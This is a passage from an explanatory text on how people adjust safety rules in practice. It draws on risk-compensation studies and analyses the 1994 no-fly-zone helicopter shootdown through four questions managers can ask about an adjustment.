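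A later study covered many more drivers. In 2009, Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang found for the US road-safety regulator that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced cars' involvement in non-fatal crashes by about 6 percent. Fatal run-off-road crashes increased, while fatal collisions with pedestrians decreased. Drivers may have taken more risks, but they may also have steered off the road in emergencies because they could now steer while braking hard, so crash counts alone can't measure how much drivers compensated for the better brakes.

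People offset some safety improvements but not others. In a 2003 study of US seat-belt laws, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found no significant evidence that belts made people drive less carefully. Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, in which people keep their perceived risk constant, has trouble explaining this difference. Rasmussen's version explains it better. He thought drivers respond to how the car handles, and a driver can feel better brakes every day but rarely feels the benefit of a belt. Managers should therefore expect people to use up a safety margin most readily when they can feel it in their work.

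Practice near a boundary can also backfire. Norway once made skid training compulsory for new drivers, and an evaluation linked it to more accidents among young men, perhaps because their confidence grew faster than their skill. Training should teach people how to recognise the boundary early and stay back from it, as well as how to recover.

### Four questions about an adjustment

To decide what to do about a particular adjustment, a manager can put four questions to the people who make it and the people it affects. Each has its own remedy, so there is no need to add up a score:

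1. **Does it use up a margin that others share?** If so, enter it in the change register with an estimate of how much it uses.
2. **Can people reverse it before it does harm?** If not, someone with authority over the hazard should approve it in advance.
3. **Does anyone rely on the old practice?** If so, go back to the old practice until they have agreed to a new one.
4. **Would anyone notice if it failed?** If not, add a check before continuing.

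If an adjustment raises none of these problems, the manager should write it into the procedure. If such adjustments stay unwritten, the rulebook describes the work less and less accurately, and people learn to ignore its rules, including the important ones.

The question about reliance is often the hardest to answer, because the people who depend on a rule may work in another unit. Paparone and Topic (2015), in *Practical drift and logistics policy*, suggest that the US Army link each logistics rule to a record of why it exists, including staff comments from before its approval. Such a record would show whom the rule was meant to protect, but not who began to rely on it later, so the manager still has to ask around.

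The no-fly zone had one adjustment to keep and one to stop. F-16 fighters sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters, so the head of one F-16 squadron made a special effort to get the helicopters' flight schedules. The F-15s didn't fly such missions, and their squadron leader made no similar effort.

| Question | F-16 squadron gets the helicopter schedules | AWACS crews skip the handover |
|---|---|---|
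| Uses a shared margin? | No, it adds protection | Yes, the zone's controller may not know that helicopters are there |
| Reversible before harm? | Yes | The habit is, but a missile launch is not |
| Does anyone rely on the old practice? | No | Yes, fighter pilots need the controller to warn them |
| Would anyone notice a failure? | Yes, pilots would miss an absent schedule | Not while helicopters stay near the border |
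| Decision | Keep it and extend it to every squadron | Stop it until all the units agree on a replacement |

Even the good adjustment did some harm because it stayed local. The overall commander flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter schedules in the F-16s' daily orders and assumed every squadron had them. After the shootdown, the military put the helicopters' flight times in the daily orders.

The units could have stopped the bad adjustment without requiring a full handover for every short visit. They could have agreed that a helicopter within five miles of the border would stay with the first controller, provided both controllers could see it on their screens, and that any flight beyond that point would need a handover.

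These answers are easier to give now than they were in 1994, but there had been a warning. According to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots complained six months before the shootdown that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters, but they got new radios only after the accident. A manager who asked in late 1993 whether anyone would notice a failure could have learned that the helicopter pilots had already noticed one.

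Nobody can work through four questions in the middle of an emergency, so people should do what the situation requires and report it afterwards, before the exception becomes a habit. They will report it only if they don't expect to be punished for a sensible departure from the rules.
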